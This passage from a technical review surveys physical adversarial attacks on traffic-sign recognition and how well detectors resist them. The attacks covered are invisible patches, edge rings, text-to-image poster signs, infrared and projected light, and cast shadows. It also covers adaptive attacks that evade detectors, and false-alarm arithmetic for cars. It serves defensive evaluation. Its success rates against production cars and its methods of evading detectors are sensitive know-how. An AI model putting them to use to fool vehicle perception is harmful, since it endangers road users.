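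A safer way to save time is to repeat less of the network's computation. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines PatchCleanser's double masking with the restricted view used in PatchGuard++. The early layers process the image once, with each feature depending on a small area, and only the later layers run again for each set of masks. Designers can choose where to divide the network. If they put most of the layers in the first part, the system runs about as fast as an undefended classifier but certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser does when run in full.

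## Alterations that do not look unusual

Masks can defeat a patch whatever it looks like. The other detectors work only if an alteration makes the sign unlike clean signs, gives it an unusual texture, has unusual influence on the output, or leads to a reading that conflicts with other information. Some alterations cause a misreading without doing any of the first three. Unlike adaptive attacks, they can do so even if the attacker does not know about the detector and targets only the recogniser.

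### A patch that is almost invisible

The first adversarial patches were garish because their makers cared only about the network's output. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) presents patches that match the picture around them. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) goes further, with patches that people can hardly see. These patches exploit the fact that people are poor at noticing changes in busy parts of a picture and changes in brightness that leave the colour alone.

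Dutta and Zhang tested IAP on general photographs and faces, with patches covering 14% of the image. On the photographs, 99.5% of the attacks made a ResNet-50 classifier label the image "toaster". The patched areas had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for the patches of Brown and colleagues. In a separate trial, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with patched ones and picked out the patched image 4.2% of the time. With MPGD, a simpler method that only limits how far each pixel may change, they picked it out 94.5% of the time.

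In about 70% of the patched images, the area that Grad-CAM marked as most important to the network did not overlap the patch. Detectors that rely on a patch being prominent can therefore miss it.

Dutta and Zhang then ran patched photographs through six defences before classifying them. Jujutsu and digital watermarking rely on saliency, Jedi relies on entropy, and SAC relies on a trained segmentation network. DIFFender and the similar DiffPAD repair the image. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still produced the answer "toaster". GDPA is an older method that makes partly transparent patches.

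| Defence | Brown and colleagues | LaVAN | GDPA | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

The contrast is sharpest for SAC, which stopped nearly all the older patches and none of the new ones. People easily spotted the patches in the MPGD column, but four of the six defences let at least 79% of them through, so whether people notice a patch is a poor guide to whether a detector will find it.

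Invisibility does not explain all of these failures. Jedi and DIFFender also let through a third or more of the oldest and most conspicuous patches, probably because the patches were so large. DIFFender did worse against large patches in its designers' own tests.

None of these images were of road signs, and IAP may work less well on signs because they are mostly flat colour, with few busy areas where a patch would be hard to notice. The attack also gets weaker as the patch gets smaller, and in the main tests the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Printed patches succeeded 70% of the time on average, but they were tested on objects other than signs.

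If such a patch worked on a sign, comparing the sign with an older photograph would probably not reveal it, because a change in the weather would alter the picture more. A certified defence would need masks for a 14% patch, far above the 2.4% that Saxena and colleagues allowed. A conflict with the sign's text or a map is most likely to expose the patch. The lettering stays legible, so a separate text model that the attacker did not target could still read it.

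### Patches along the outline

A patch can also go unnoticed because of where it is placed. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the patch to a thin ring along the edge of the sign, which leaves the digits and symbols uncovered. The ring takes up less than a tenth of the image on average, and the method keeps the ring's average colour close to that of its surroundings.

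The researchers attacked four classifiers trained on Chinese signs, using 265 test images. When they had full knowledge of each network, their best success rates were between 80% and 92%. They then printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The printed rings fooled the network they were designed for 78.3% of the time, and the other three between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. All four networks classified the clean prints correctly.

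Success fell with distance even over that short range, though the small prints may be partly the cause. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side. On one of the smallest signs in GTSRB, 15 pixels across, the ring would be narrower than one pixel, so the attack seems unlikely to work on a distant sign.

Ji and colleagues tested no detectors, but their measurements suggest that the ring is less subtle than its average colour implies. Pixels changed by an average of 6.3 levels across the whole image, on a scale that presumably runs from 0 to 255. All of that change is in the ring, which covers less than a tenth of the image, so pixels there changed by more than 60 levels on average, about a quarter of the full range.

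Even so, an autoencoder could miss the ring. In the earlier example, an ordinary clean sign had a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a clean sign in glare had 0.0144. If a ring covers 10% of the sign and the autoencoder's copy is off by 0.25 there, the error is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.0625, or 0.0085. A threshold low enough to catch the ring would also flag the sign in glare. A texture detector has a similar problem, because the border is already one of the sharpest edges on a sign.

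The ring also defeats defences that assume a compact patch. The smallest square that contains it covers the whole sign, so no PatchCleanser mask can cover the ring and leave the sign readable. But because the digits are untouched, a separate model that reads them would probably produce a different result from the classifier. Comparing the sign with an older photograph might also reveal the ring, since a change of 60 levels is large. However, the comparison would have to distinguish the ring from ordinary damage, which Chen and Ren found is often at a sign's edge.

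### A whole sign face

With a sticker or a ring, a detector can at least compare the alteration with the rest of the sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that removes that possibility by designing the complete sign face. It does this with a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions. The result is meant to look like street art or an advertisement to people and like a particular road sign to a detector. In one example of this appearing attack, a poster with a ghost painted on it passes for a stop sign.

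The researchers printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames, averaged over angles, distances and lighting. It reported a false 5 km/h limit in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. It reported the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sun but 47.8% at night.

The posters also worked on systems other than the one used to design them. In sunlight, six other detectors reported the false stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. Two production cars from leading brands displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. That rate is far higher than Wang and colleagues measured for published hiding attacks on commercial cars, although two cars are a small sample.

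People were harder to fool than the detectors that look for patches. Of 121 participants, only 21% thought the altered images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Many also found the altered images odd, with only 41% saying they were likely to appear in daily life.

| Defence | False signs still detected as signs | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
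| SAC | 58% | not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard left genuine signs alone but had almost no effect on the attack's success rate. NutNet looks best of the three in the other columns, but the last column shows that it removed nearly all the genuine signs and fewer of the false ones. If a car passed equal numbers of genuine and false signs, about 11 of every 12 signs remaining after NutNet would be false.

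Ma and colleagues attribute this to false signs differing so little from genuine ones that a defence removes both or keeps both. NutNet learned what is normal from ordinary scenes, so a real stop sign may register as just as abnormal as a ghost on a poster.

An autoencoder trained only on stop signs, as Ersü's were, might work better. It would probably reproduce the ghost poorly because its training images showed only four white letters there. Ma and colleagues did not test such an autoencoder.

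They did test ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning agrees with the features behind its label. It caught the posters without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read that text. This fits their finding that people depend on the word on a stop sign far more than the detector does. When they left the word off a false stop sign, people recognised it as a stop sign only 19% of the time, while the detector did so 82% of the time.

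A defense could therefore exploit a weakness in the attack with a rule that every stop sign must say "STOP", like the rules in KEMLP. An attacker could satisfy the rule by adding the word legibly, but people would then be much more likely to mistake the poster for a stop sign too. Only a record of sign locations would expose such a forged sign.

### Light that leaves the surface unchanged

Light can change what the camera records without altering the sign's surface. Strictly speaking, the sign hasn't been tampered with, and a maintenance crew that arrives later may find nothing wrong.

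Near-infrared light is invisible to people, but many camera sensors detect it. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a small infrared display in front of a German 30 km/h sign and drove towards it at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park. Seven classifiers mislabelled between 23% and 98% of the frames, depending on the classifier and the run.

This attack is almost the reverse of DiffSign. People see nothing unusual, but the camera records a bright shape with a magenta fringe. A simple colour check written for that camera caught 55% to 99% of the attacked images, depending on the set-up, and raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 clean ones. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) detected 96% of infrared laser attacks from the physical properties of the reflections.

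In Kühr and colleagues' test, a filter that blocks infrared light stopped the display attack completely. But the filter may make the camera worse at seeing in the dark, and fitting one to cars already on the road may not be feasible.

Visible light from a projector is harder for some detectors to find. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected computed patterns onto a stop sign. In dim light (120 lux), a classifier trained on German signs failed to report a stop sign in 99.96% of frames. At 600 lux, slightly brighter than a typical office, it failed in 12.8%, so the attack is mainly a threat at dusk, at night or on very dark days.

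SentiNet missed at least 93% of the attacked frames in every test. It is designed to find a small region with unusual influence, but the projected pattern spreads over the whole sign. Training the classifier on attacked images worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate at 120 lux from 99.96% to 20.2%. But Lovisotto and colleagues did not recompute the pattern against the retrained classifier, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

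The brightness check in GhostBusters might also help, since a projector adds light to the sign. But it was trained on complete signs projected onto other surfaces, whereas here only a pattern is projected onto a real sign.

### Shadows

Shadows are the hardest alteration for any definition of "anomalous" to cover. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that shadows in photographs reduced lightness to 43% of normal on average but changed colour very little. They then used cardboard to cast a shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed it with an approaching camera. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 95.9% of them as 35 mph, so a majority vote over successive frames would also have given 35 mph.

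LISA and GTSRB both contain clean signs in shadow, so a detector trained on those images learns to treat shadows as normal. A shadow also has a smooth interior and few edges, which leaves little for a texture detector to find. On a shadowed speed limit sign, the digits would probably still be the most influential region, as they are on any speed limit sign.

Comparing a sign's appearance with an older photograph isn't much help either, because the shadows on a sign change from hour to hour. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applied the attack to Street View images of real signs, and Street View often holds several views of the same place. If the classifier read the speed limit as 25 in an older view and 35 in today's, the readings would conflict even though neither picture looked abnormal. A map that listed the limit as 25 would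 also conflict with today's reading.

Timing can make the cause even harder to find. Zhong and colleagues simulated eight German speed limit signs and showed that the shadow of a fixed object could cause a misreading around a chosen time of day but be harmless before and after. The misreadings lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes, so an inspector who came an hour later would see a sign that both people and networks read correctly.

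A branch or a lamp post could in principle cast a harmful shadow with no attacker involved. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) considers snow in a similar role and describes earlier work on fallen leaves. In such cases, the recogniser may be failing under ordinary conditions, with no tampering to detect.

The remedy then is to improve the recogniser. When Zhong and colleagues added random shadows to the training images, the attack's success rate fell from about 98% to 59% on American signs and from about 90% to 74% on German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signs. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) instead gives the classifier an adaptive threshold map alongside the original image. The map marks each pixel as light or dark relative to its neighbours, so the outline of a digit can remain visible inside a shadow.

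## Attackers who know the detector

Shadows and naturalistic patches can get past a detector even if the attacker does not know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and designs the alteration to fool both the detector and the recogniser. A detection rate measured on ordinary attacks is a poor guide to how often adaptive attacks succeed, because ordinary attacks are not designed to avoid detection.

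### Why knowledge of the detector helps

A detector, like the recogniser, takes an image and returns a score. An attacker with a copy of the detector can change the image slightly and see whether the score rises or falls. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can compute how the score responds to every pixel at once. The argument that detectors fail against such attackers assumes that the attacker has the detector or can train a close approximation, and that at least one printable pattern both fools the recogniser and passes the detector. If so, the attacker can look for that pattern with the same kind of search that produced the original attack.

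The least certain part is whether such a pattern exists. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue, a sticker covering only 20 pixels can take more than 10¹⁴⁴ forms. But if the detector measures exactly the property that makes the attack work, none of them will both fool the vision system and evade the detector.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues attacked their own detector, SpaNN, with an objective that has the general form

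(1 − γ) · R(p) + γ · D(p)

Here p is the pattern, R is low when the recogniser makes the error the attacker wants, and D is the detector's score. The attacker tries to minimise the total. The weight γ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and near 1 the attacker cares almost only about avoiding it. The argument succeeds if some value of γ gives a pattern with both R and D low.

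### How earlier defences failed

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. The images were small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and the attacks made faint changes across the whole image. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as the digits.

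One of the ten was a classifier with an extra class for attacked images. It flagged 98.5% of attacks on digits when the attacker did not know about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete system, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than before. Another detector measured how close an image's internal features were to those of the training images. On the everyday objects, it scored the attacked image as more normal than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Any detector that measures distance from clean signs could have the same weakness.

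Some defences appear to work because they disrupt the attacker's search for a successful pattern. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the attack more effective. A defence that rounds pixel values, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search stops even if a successful pattern is close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed they could withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on missing, random or otherwise unusable gradients. The researchers substituted usable approximations and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

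Patch defences did no better when Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested LGS and the saliency-based digital watermarking defence in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs under attacks that did not account for the defence and attacks that did.

| Defence | Patch width | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
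| LGS | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| LGS | 52 pixels | 75% | 5% |
| LGS | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 52 pixels | 49% | 8% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

These attacks were not the strongest possible, because the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. Naseer and colleagues, who designed LGS, had reported that it withstood one of the techniques Athalye and colleagues used against defences with unusable gradients. Designers who run adaptive tests on their own defence can therefore miss an attack that outsiders find.

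### Whether detecting an attack is easier than resisting it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that for many attacks, detection is only slightly easier than correct classification, even though a system can raise an alarm without knowing what the sign says.

Suppose a detector is reliable for changes up to size ε. It reads the clean image correctly, and for every image within a distance ε of the clean one, it either gives the right reading or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never raises an alarm:

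1. Run the detector. If it raises no alarm, return its reading.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one, and return the reading of that image.

If an attacker has changed a clean image by at most ε/2, the search will find an image, because the clean one is within ε/2 of the image received. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. The detector is reliable at that distance and has accepted the image, so its reading is correct. The new classifier therefore withstands every change up to ε/2.

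The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on attacked photographs, compared with 30% for the best existing classifier. The implied classifier would be slow, but Tramèr argues that robust classifiers have been limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power, so its slowness does not make the result much more believable. More likely, the detectors' designers had tested mostly fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

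The proof does not carry over directly to patches. It relies on a measure of distance in which two changes combined are never larger than the sum of their sizes. Patch size, usually measured as the number of adjoining pixels covered, lacks this property. If one small patch is in the top left corner of a sign and another in the bottom right, the smallest single patch that contains both covers almost the whole sign. Tramèr identifies this obstacle and leaves the question open.

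A version that counts patches does work, by the same reasoning. A detector that is reliable against any two patches of a given size implies a slow classifier that withstands any one. Suppose an attacker adds one patch to a clean image. The search tries every image that differs from the received one by a single patch, which includes the clean image. Any image it finds differs from the clean image by at most two patches, so the detector reads it correctly.

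SpaNN's results can be checked this way. It correctly labelled 96.6% of ImageNet photographs as clean or attacked when the attacks used two patches, each covering about 2% of the image. If half of the test photographs were clean, its false positive rate and miss rate add up to about 7%. If that held for every pair of patches, a slow classifier could withstand any single patch on about 93% of the photographs that the original network classified correctly. PatchCleanser certified about 63% of ImageNet photographs against one patch of that size. The comparison is rough, because certified accuracy is a lower limit and counts photographs that the classifier gets wrong without a patch as failures. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that SpaNN would remain 96.6% accurate against an attacker who designed the patches to evade it.

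### The largest comparison of patch defences

The broadest evidence comes from the benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). The researchers used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, then applied each type to 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images. They tested nine defences without guarantees on these images and two certified defences in a smaller comparison. All the tests involved detecting people. Most of the patches hide a person, and a few make the detector report a person who is not there.

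The table gives average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of detector and hiding attack. Ad-YOLO is an object detector with an added "patch" class, and Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network.

| Defence | Clean images | Hiding attacks, average | Hiding attacks, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not reported |
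| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within a point of one another on average, but 15 points apart in the worst case. The worst-case column matters more for security because an attacker can choose the worst case.

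Two entries do not quite represent the original methods. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the researchers changed LGS to cover suspect regions instead of smoothing them, and rebuilt DIFFender partly from its description because the published code was incomplete.

In the smaller comparison, which used a single attack method, the two certified defences scored between 68 and 72, while PAD and NutNet scored above 80. The attack was not designed to defeat any of the defences, so the test could not show the benefit of the certified defences' guarantees.

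#### Finding the patch and restoring the detection

NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but NutNet stopped more attacks from succeeding.

The location score is the overlap between the true patch and the predicted mask, divided by their combined area. If a patch has 100 pixels, a mask that covers only 60 of them scores 0.6. A mask that covers the whole patch and 100 pixels of background scores only 0.5, but it removes the attack completely. PAD tended to make masks that were too large, while SAC tended to make them small. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but were worse at restoring the detection of the person when the patch was large, probably because a large patch hides more of the body.

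A mask that is too large could do much more harm on signs than on people. A person remains recognisable with part of a sleeve covered, but a speed limit may depend on one digit. NutNet came first in this benchmark, yet it removed nearly all the genuine signs in Ma and colleagues' tests. A ranking based on people is therefore weak evidence about which defence would work best on signs.

The benchmark also includes a small physical test, with 30 printed patches and 540 frames from a phone. PAD was near the top in the digital tests but did worse than many of the other defences in the physical test because it often mistook people for patches.

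#### Why naturalistic patches get through

Most of the defences did little against two patches that look like pictures of dogs. The gain in average precision ranged from −6 to 13 points, compared with 11 to 43 for three more conspicuous designs. But the dog patches were also weaker attacks. Average precision stayed above 70 without any defence, so the defences could regain only about 20 points. That limit doesn't explain SAC's failure, since SAC regained none of them.

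The researchers' measurements suggest that defences miss naturalistic patches because these are unlike the patches the defences were built to find. They compared patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the internal features of a standard network. The conspicuous patches were mostly close to one another, and the dog patches were farther away. Another common explanation is that naturalistic patches lack the fine, high-frequency detail that gives other patches away, but the researchers found little difference in the frequencies.

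The patch design TC-EGA is an apparent exception that fits the same explanation. It is too conspicuous to be mistaken for a natural picture, but it got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. Among patches computed against YOLOv2, it was 163 units from T-SEA, another conspicuous design, while one of the dog patches was only 90 units from T-SEA. Evasion seems to depend on whether a patch is unfamiliar, and an adaptive attacker can make one unfamiliar on purpose.

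#### What retraining gains

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training data should help. The researchers retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their collection and tested each against seven attack methods, including two left out of the training data. The mean gain in average precision was 15.1 points, and the median was about 8. One exceptional case raised the mean, in which SAC went from 4.2 to 71.3 against a patch called AdvCloak.

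Against AdvCloak, one of the two methods left out, NAPGuard improved from 52.2 to 73.2, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3 to 22.4. Retraining NAPGuard instead on Apricot, an older collection with 60 types of patch, lowered its score against AdvCloak to 43.9. None of these results shows how a retrained defence would cope with patches designed to defeat it.

#### Which defences held against adaptive attacks

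*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* then tests the nine defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how each defence works. It concludes that these attacks can largely bypass existing defences, with some exceptions. They easily defeated SAC and LGS but had little effect on PAD. DIFFender resisted them better than NutNet, and Jedi and Z-Mask were relatively robust.

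PAD's result is limited evidence that it can resist an attacker who knows how it works. The researchers could not compute gradients through the Segment Anything Model inside PAD, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings, hoping PAD would miss it. This attack failed, but nobody used PAD's output to search for a patch that would evade it. Several other defences had also looked strong until Athalye and colleagues broke them by working around missing gradients.

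The researchers tested SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet by rerunning adaptive attacks that the defences' own designers had published. SAC failed even against its designers' attack. For the defences that withstood these attacks, the test repeats a known result and does not show what a determined outsider could do.

### Whether avoiding detection weakens the attack

Defenders can reply that an attack needs certain properties to work. Jedi, for example, looks for high entropy. If a patch needs many varied pixels to work, an attacker who lowers its entropy to escape Jedi also weakens the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives this as the reason Jedi and Z-Mask remained effective.

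The SpaNN experiment supports the general idea. Byrd Victorica and colleagues computed patches to hide people from YOLOv2, using seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95. As γ rose, the patches became harder to detect but hid fewer people, and their effect fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate.

A patch that works less often can be more useful to an attacker if it evades the detector more often. Suppose an ordinary patch works 90% of the time and the detector catches 90% of the working ones, so 9% of attempts succeed undetected. If an adaptive patch works only 50% of the time but the detector catches just 10% of the working ones, 45% of attempts succeed undetected, five times as many. Researchers therefore need to report how often a patch both works and evades the detector, since separate curves for attack success and detection do not show this.

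The same patches also reduced the detection rates of Jedi and Themis, although nobody had designed them to evade either detector. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that the rates fell much further than the two detectors' designers had reported for adaptive attacks. This seems to refute the claim about entropy, but the test probably counted some harmless patches as missed. In this experiment, Jedi and Themis raised an alarm only if covering the suspect region changed the output, and covering a patch that has no effect doesn't change it.

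A simpler objection for traffic signs is that McAfee's tape, plain stickers and shadows can all cause misreadings while adding very little entropy. A patch on a person's shirt has to overcome a lot of evidence that a person is there, which may be why it needs so much detail, but an attacker can change the evidence on a sign by altering the shape of one digit.

### Randomness, complexity and secrecy

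A defence that behaves differently each time is harder to attack, because the attacker cannot know which version will process the image. The detector that did best against Carlini and Wagner ran the classifier about 30 times with different parts switched off at random, and flagged images whose outputs varied. Their first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then looked for changes that would fool many random versions at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On the photographs of objects, the changes had to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible to people.

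Having to make a larger change matters less for a sticker attack, because the attacker can use any printable colour within the sticker. Sticker attacks such as RP2 already average over many distances and lighting conditions, and a random defence adds one more thing to average over. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that defences based on random noise often appear strong mostly because they disrupt gradients, and remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

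Complexity also slows the defender. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. The car has a fraction of a second to check a sticker that the attacker can spend days computing.

Carmakers do not publish their networks, and attacks computed on other models have mostly failed on commercial cars. This lack of access is the strongest practical argument against worrying about attackers who know the detector, but secrecy protects less than it seems to if an attacker can build a good substitute. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the random detector on different halves of a collection of digit images, computed attacks on one copy and tried them on the other. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes were allowed to be 15% larger.

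Those copies had the same design and similar data, which an outsider would struggle to match for a car. But anyone can buy the car and show it printed signs in a private yard until one works. Every car of that model with the same software then has the same weakness. Lack of access therefore makes an attack slower and more expensive, but is a poor basis for calling a detector secure.

### What a sound evaluation includes

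Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Without a proof, the best evidence for a defence is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed, so an evaluation has to show how hard they tried.

That means attacking the detector and recogniser together, with several versions of the objective. The random detector survived the first version that Carlini and Wagner tried, and they would have reported it as strong if they had stopped there. It also means checking that the attack itself works. An attacker who may repaint the entire sign should succeed every time, so a lower rate points to a fault in the attack. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs of unusable gradients:

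- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

A defence that shows any of these symptoms needs to be tested with a better attack. Popovic and colleagues warn that some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual symptoms, so their absence proves little.

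The results should include the attack success rate with the detector running. Carlini and Wagner ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because accuracy alone can hide the fact that a detector is useless. A detector with 60% accuracy might catch a fifth of attacks with no false alarms, or catch most attacks while flagging many clean images. They also recommend testing on more than one image dataset and releasing the code. Seven of the ten detectors they studied had no released code, so they had to rebuild those detectors before attacking them.

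Defences should be tested on images as imperfect as those from a car's camera. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, a set of patches made the ResNet-18 classifier give the attacker's chosen answer 46% of the time on ordinary photographs and 78% of the time when they added camera-like random noise. For ResNet-50, the rate rose from 7% to 28%. A defence tested only on sharp images may therefore face weaker attacks in the lab than on a dark, wet road.

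For signs, the attacks should also include low-texture alterations, such as plain tape over part of a digit, and printed alterations photographed from a moving car. Each result should be reported with the size, number and position of the alterations the attacker was allowed. Even then, accuracy under the strongest attack tried is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack possible. Where a certified method exists for the same type of sign and size of patch, the detector's accuracy can be compared with that method's certified accuracy. A detector that appears to do far better should be tested against stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

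## False alarms and responses in a moving vehicle

Even a detector that withstands informed attackers could be a poor addition to a car. Almost every sign the car passes is genuine, so the detector's value depends on how often it flags genuine signs as tampered and on what the car does after an alarm.

### Why most alarms would be false

Nobody has measured how many road signs carry an attack, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose attackers have altered one sign in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of the attacked signs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of alarms that are real is then

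(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.94%

Out of a million signs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 attacked ones and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Catching every attack would barely change this, because nearly all the alarms come from signs that were not attacked.

Graffiti and dirt cause more false alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier example of harmless stickers, that 5% of signs have harmless marks and the detector flags 40% of those signs. These figures are also invented.

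| Type of sign | Number per million | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmlessly marked | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| Clean | 949,900 | 1% | 9,499 |

Only 95 of the 29,594 alarms are now real, or about one in 312. A car that passes 100 signs a day would raise about three false alarms a day and meet an attacked sign once every 100 days.

Some alarms about graffiti are useful, though. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which presents an attack on the Faster R-CNN detector, also shows ordinary stop signs, marked with graffiti or stickers, that people would read easily but the detector mislabels. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

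Even if no signs had graffiti, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. Few published detectors come close to that rate. The infrared colour check of Kühr and colleagues does, but it covers only one kind of attack.

A car could also require two detectors to agree. If both have the rates assumed above and make independent mistakes, about 47% of their joint alarms would be real. If half of each detector's false alarms are on signs that the other also flags falsely, that share would be below 2%.

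### Attacks on commercial cars

Many attacked signs may have no effect on a particular car. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four car models and reported at the NDSS security conference in 2025 that 28 of 30 combinations failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers on those attacks. If 6.67% of attacked signs fooled a given car, only about six of the 95 real alarms in the first example would prevent an error, or one in every 1,600 alarms overall.

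But that average is a poor guide for owners of the one vulnerable model, because the two successful combinations fooled its stop sign recognition in 100% of runs.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate. In this design, a car remembers a sign it has detected until it drives past. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect the sign. An appearing attack may need to work only once, because the car stores the false sign as it would a real one.

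Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign, and an attack works at each one with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability p¹⁰ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Success at one moment | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
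| 99% | 90% | almost always |

Successive frames are not independent. If an attack works either at all ten moments or at none, memory makes no difference. A car may also wait for several detections before it stores a sign, which would make appearing attacks harder. Even so, for a car with memory, a per-frame success rate probably overstates the danger of hiding attacks and understates the danger of appearing attacks.

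DiffSign's false signs had a 97% success rate on two production cars, which fits this pattern. After each run, Ma and colleagues moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a success could not carry over into the next run.

A single late detection may still be harmless. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs but never for false signs made with older methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to detection range. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised DiffSign's sign from as far as 30 metres away, but one of the older designs from only about 15 metres.

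### When an alarm has to come

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, a defence against hiding attacks doesn't have to work in every frame. A repair method that restores the sign in only 20% of frames still gives the car an 89% chance of detecting it at least once in ten independent attempts. Once the sign is in memory, later failures to detect it don't matter.

An appearing attack allows no such delay. The detector must raise the alarm before the car stores the false sign, or the software must be able to delete the sign afterwards. A detector that combines votes from 30 frames may not produce a result until after the car has begun to brake.

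The rule for combining alarms matters as much as their timing. Suppose the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a genuine sign at each of ten moments. If one alarm is enough to reject a sign, the car rejects 9.6% of genuine signs. If the car rejects a sign only when the detector flags it all ten times, it almost never rejects a genuine one. But if the detector catches a false sign 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that it misses the sign at least once and the car accepts it. These figures again assume that the detector's results at different moments are independent.

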